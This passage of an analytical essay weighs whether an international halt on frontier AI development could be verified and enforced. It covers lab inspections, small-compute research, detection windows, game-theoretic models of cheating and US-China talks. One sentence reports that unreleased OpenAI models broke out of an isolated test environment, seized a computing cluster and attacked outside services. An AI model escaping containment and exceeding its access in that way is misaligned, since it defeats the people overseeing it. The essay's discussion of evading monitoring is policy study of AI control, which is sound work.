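One objection is that inspectors from a rival government could learn a company's secrets. Amodei has offered outside evaluators similar access to Anthropic, but letting in a rival government would be riskier. Choussat and Khoja reply that the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees change companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal chat. Spies can bribe or coerce them, and hackers can steal both research and models. If a country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up with its algorithms, so inspection would give away less than it might seem.

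This argument is reasonable for research ideas in companies with weak security, but less convincing for military work or for a company that has started to protect itself properly. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads inside each other's bases, but counting warheads does not teach anyone how to build one. An inspector could learn a great deal from a lab's code and experiment logs, and a government with hidden chips could use that knowledge. Whole-lab inspection is the quickest option technically, but it requires more political trust than Cankaya's system and depends just as much on finding the chips.

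### Research too small to see

Some AI research needs so few chips that neither approach is likely to find it outside the known labs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) covers 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them could have been developed on no more than eight H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep twice that many unmonitored.

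The figure probably understates the compute that researchers used. Barnett counted the experiments in the original papers, which leave out many failed attempts and later tests at full scale. The compute used to develop new innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. But researchers with fewer chips might have found ways to do the same work with less compute.

Random inspections would not help much, even at known sites. Barnett's other limit, which also allowed about half of the innovations, was roughly 10²¹ FLOP, or 12 days of computing on one H100 at full speed. Under the assumptions of Shavit's original case, catching an experiment of that size among 100,000 chips would take about 7.6 million inspections a year, or 76 per chip.

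In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites Barnett's finding and knows of no method that could reliably find all such small clusters. Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help enforce a ban on some kinds of research. Eight of them look for covert projects, twelve monitor organisations that have declared themselves, five check the use of declared chips, and three try to stop dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading.

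Many of the 28 methods work only on people. Whistleblower rewards, interviews, lie detectors, sting operations and signed statements depend on someone who might talk or who fears punishment. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. That seems plausible for human researchers, who have careers and freedom to lose, but the threat of prison will not deter copies of a model.

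Chip checks matter more when the researchers are AI systems. Software could scan prompts and answers for forbidden research, or chips could refuse to run any model not on an approved list. Governments could also monitor AI systems more closely than people, with fewer legal and ethical objections. But users can disguise their requests, and nobody can yet prove that a model is incapable of AI research. Automated code review would work on both human and AI researchers. Preventing anyone from building models that can do AI research would have been simpler, but it does not help once such models exist.

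Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automating AI research makes it harder. A covert project currently needs both chips and rare experts. Once models can do the research, it needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and running the model takes relatively few chips.

Inspectors could still limit the damage with one of Scher's preferred checks, which is to review training on monitored chips for methods that were unknown before the halt. A covert group might invent a better algorithm on eight hidden chips, but it would probably want a large monitored cluster to train a frontier model with that algorithm, and the review could expose it there. The check would not work against a group with enough hidden chips to train the model on them.

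## Whether detection and response could be fast enough

A halt can survive some cheating if the other side can both detect it and respond in time. Governments also need time beforehand to build the monitoring, and fast automated research could leave them very little.

### Building the system

Estimates of the preparation time range from almost nothing to decades, largely because they describe different systems. Choussat and Khoja think inspectors could start work inside the labs as soon as governments let them in. Harack and colleagues estimate from several months for devices outside the chips to several years for features inside them. Plan A allows one to two years. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and have the infrastructure in place in 2030.

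The programme that IFP proposed in August 2026 gives a better idea of how much work remains. A consortium of government and industry would set up test clusters, and an ideal one might cost tens of millions of dollars. Teams would use small clusters of real hardware to try to cheat on mock agreements or to catch others cheating. The consortium would also build a pilot data centre whose work outsiders can verify, and IFP expects this to take several attempts. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on this technology.

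*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, is at the pessimistic end of the range. Earlier arms-control regimes, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust", and Anthropic does not expect to have that long. The comparison may be too pessimistic about infrastructure, since a state in an emergency could install sensors and post guards fairly quickly, but it is harder to see how trust could be built faster.

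IFP thinks governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. That is a serious problem for a policy of slowing only the most dangerous research, but less of one for a halt, because a shutdown works without anyone knowing what each chip is computing. But a shutdown would also take away the existing models that a halt could otherwise leave in use, so starting late means giving up much more.

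### Research on a fixed number of chips

The coalition could stop the supply of new chips but leave the old ones running. This would slow progress quickly if a shortage of chips for experiments is what limits automated research, because smarter or more numerous AI researchers would then add little. But if better thinking can replace experiments, progress could keep accelerating on the existing chips.

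In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for fixed compute, but if it is below 1, fixed compute eventually limits progress however much labour a lab adds. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would allow runaway progress on existing chips. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave −0.10, or effectively zero, which would rule it out. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the model accounts for that growth, and data from four companies with human researchers may be a poor guide to research done by AI.

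Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued the same year that a compute shortage probably would not prevent rapid progress, at least in its early stages. Automated researchers could choose better experiments, learn more from small ones, and find more efficient algorithms that let the same chips run more experiments. Barnett's finding that many important innovations needed only a few chips gives this some support, although small experiments don't always show which ideas will work at full scale. Anthropic expects the pace of fully automated research to depend on the supply of compute or on how fast AI systems find ways to use it more efficiently.

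In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes a middle position. In Gan's model, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress. Research with a given amount of compute also becomes ten times faster as models advance from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. That advance takes 18 months if compute grows as usual. Gan's equations imply that it would take about 32 months if compute stopped growing at the start. Stretching it to ten years would require cutting research compute to about 7% of its starting level.

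On these assumptions, a cap on new chips gains a little over a year. It might gain much more if chips are the bottleneck, but a government could not know that in advance. A halt would therefore have to restrict the chips already running.

### Noticing a breakout

At declared sites, the time needed to detect a forbidden training run depends on the method. Shavit's sampling scheme could find one within 30 days of its end, and inspectors inside a lab might notice one within days of its start. If capabilities jumped every week, as in IFP's most worrying scenarios, a 30-day delay would cover about four jumps. Finding a hidden site may depend on a whistleblower or a chance satellite image, so nobody can promise how long it would take.

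An American assessment of the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, distinguished collecting information from judging whether a violation matters and having countermeasures ready in time. Each step takes time, and a government deciding whether to restart an AI race will want to be sure of its evidence. Monitoring software could itself be vulnerable. In July 2026, as IFP recounts, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

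### The shrinking response window

Gan's model gives the response window a length. It has a leader and a follower, and the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. If the leader stops and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up after *T* months:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

- *G* is the capability gap when the leader stops.
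- *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying.
- *a* is the follower's monthly progress from its own research.

Copying gets slower as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. A leader that stops therefore stays ahead for longer than its nominal lead. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from copying needs 12 months to catch up.

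During a pause, neither side's models improve, but their data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports a similar rate for world AI chip capacity, which has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022. A follower that waits before cheating therefore has more chips to cheat with. If it started 12 months into the pause, it would need only 8.61 months to catch up, and after 24 months only 5.74. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough if the follower cheated at the start of the pause, but too slow if it waited a year.

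Whether the agreement holds then depends on what each country gains from it. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, an open race is worth 1.0, and a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheating country gets only 1.0, as in an open race. Cheating stops being the better choice once the chance of detection reaches about 32%.

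Suppose monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* per month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires:

m ≥ 0.383 / w

Each country pays 27*m* for monitoring and will not pay more than the 1.5 it gains over an open race, which limits *m* to 0.0556. At that limit, deterrence works only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this critical value at month 18.9, after which neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter the follower. Other inputs give very different dates:

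| Case | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
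| Rival is six months behind but has equal compute | Never holds |

Matched safety research makes mutual restraint more valuable by making it safer. In the example, it cuts the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. A rival with equal compute is harder to deter because it relies on its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. It would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement with this rival could at least begin.

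These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without data, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The result also depends on counting a country as having lost once its rival overtakes the frozen frontier. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a leader that waits to the end loses its lead but still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The model therefore assumes that even a temporary lead is worth a lot.

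The main example may overstate the prospects of a deal between the United States and China. In that example, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. IFP estimates that China has about a tenth of American compute, which would put it between two of Gan's other cases. The agreement lasts until month 8.0 in one and month 2.5 in the other. IFP also estimates that the United States leads by about eight months, which would make the agreement last somewhat longer.

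Gan also assumes that the follower cheats with its whole research programme. A project limited to hidden chips would be slower, but by less than its small share of the chips suggests. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a project with 1% of the programme's chips would run at a tenth of its speed.

My larger doubt would concern the standard of deterrence.

Gan's condition makes cheating unprofitable only on average. At the start of the pause, with the minimum monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. The stricter standard makes sense if a single successful breakout could be catastrophic.

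### Freezing chip production or preparing to destroy chips

In Gan's model, only growth in compute shortens the window, so the window would stop shrinking if chip production stopped. Barnett and colleagues think governments could already shut chip plants in a way that others could verify, which makes stopping production one of the more practical parts of a halt. In reality, better algorithms could still shorten the window. IFP says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, although a ban on research would presumably slow that.

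Plan A instead calls for building more compute during the slowdown. Some supervised progress would continue, preferably through larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because inspectors can guard chips but algorithms leak. Extra compute would also let developers use safer, less efficient methods.

The danger is that if a deal failed, both sides would have far more chips than they had before it. By Gan's figures, after a two-year pause, a full-speed programme could do in 6.5 months what would have taken 18 months when the pause began.

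Plan A's remedy is to put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend data centres that close to its rival, so each would prepare to destroy its own chips there if the deal collapsed. Both would then rely on smaller reserves of chips, in proportions agreed in advance. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

The arrangement is clever, but it depends on willing hosts, demolition equipment that works when needed, and governments that will actually destroy an enormous investment. It also does nothing about hidden chips, which are harder to rule out when there are more chips in the world.

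### Answering a breakout

A government that detects a breakout can resume its own development, impose sanctions, sabotage the project or use force. Sanctions are probably too slow on their own, since a country that already has enough chips could finish its project before a shortage slowed it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states could deter a rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, beginning with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Sabotage could work faster, but the attacker has to know where the chips are, and strikes on a nuclear power could start a war.

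In Gan's model, the leader responds to a violation by resuming development. This requires no knowledge of where the hidden chips are, but it deters the rival only if the rival believes the threat. Gan also ran the game with the higher risks of the underlying scenario, in which an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat is not credible. After about six months of safety research, the risk of racing falls enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

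If the chance that a race ends in catastrophe is lower, at 28%, the threat to race is credible from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it can hold only until month 0.1. The exact dates depend on the same arbitrary payoffs, but the difficulty is real, because people who support a halt because they think a race would probably be fatal cannot easily make a credible threat to race.

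Plan A treats political failure as more likely than a successful covert project. One author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. Another puts the chance of a covert project overtaking the deal, or coming close enough to force the other parties to act, at around 20%, even though such a project might have only about 0.5% of world compute. Both figures are personal judgements. If the 50% risk were spread evenly over time, a five-year pause would fail about 29% of the time and a 30-year halt almost 90% of the time. This is a serious problem for MIRI's proposal, which might have to last for decades.

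Openness reduces one of these risks but increases the other. Plan A would make AI research public, which would help each side see what the other is doing but also help covert projects. One of its authors estimates that such projects could use about 38% of all capability progress under full research transparency, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

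### Where the two governments stand

The US and China are talking about AI, but neither has agreed to slow it down. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and Xi Jinping visited Washington in September (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). On 8 September, shortly before Xi's visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow frontier models the same month.

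The Center for American Progress suggests that, by Bessent's reasoning, Chinese cooperation might change the American position. In a post, China's state broadcaster set two conditions for talks. The two sides would have to distinguish genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and the United States would have to show that any rules also bind its own companies.

At their September meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In early November Trump sounded slightly more open. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" but refused to let regulation put the US behind China. On 10 November Bessent described a new dialogue on "superintelligence", in which the two governments would exchange methods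 for testing models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Bessent expected the leaders to advance it when they met in Shenzhen the following week.

An alert channel could carry a warning about a breakout, but nothing Bessent described involves counting chips or admitting inspectors. IFP wants the United States to use the dialogue to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept and who would do the checks. Those talks would be an early step in building the system, and neither government would have to agree to a halt first.
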